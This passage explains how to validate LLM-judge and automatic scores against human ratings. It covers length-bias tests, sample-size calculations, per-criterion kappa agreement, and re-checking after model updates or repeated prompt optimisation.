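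A test of an automatic score should also include cases where people's preferences go against the score's suspected bias. *BiasReducer* (2026) built such a test from 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers. In each pair, one answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting, but people preferred the shorter one, so a grader that rewards only length would get every pair wrong.

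Collecting this evidence takes many human ratings. Suppose the company can accept an error of 0.15 in its estimate of an instruction's effect, half of the 0.3 it wants to detect. If human and automatic scores each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.7, the difference between them has a variance of 0.6. Estimating how much the instruction changes the grader's error to within 0.15, with 95 per cent confidence, then takes about 205 human ratings per prompt. Measuring the instruction's effect directly takes only 175. Testing the grader this way therefore makes sense only if the company will use it on many later prompts.

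Narrow questions are the best place to start using an automatic score instead of human judgment. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), annotators and an LLM judge decided whether responses violated specific rules. Kappa was 0.71 between the judge and people and 0.76 between pairs of people, though the comparison covered only 90 responses. The travel company could probably trust an LLM judge to decide whether a reply promises a refund long before it could trust one to decide whether a reply is pleasant to read.

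A study that uses an automatic score should check its agreement with human judgment separately for each criterion. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) studied replies to users with signs of psychosis. The majority vote of three judges agreed well with the human consensus overall, with a kappa of 0.74, but kappa for individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 0.97.

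The evidence also goes out of date. Norman and colleagues note that providers sometimes change hosted models without announcing it, which could change the grader's errors. And if the company keeps whichever edits raise the automatic score, it will tend to keep edits that exploit those errors, so a metric that was accurate for the first version of the prompt may be wrong about the twentieth. Having people rate a small sample of outputs after each major revision would catch large errors of this kind.
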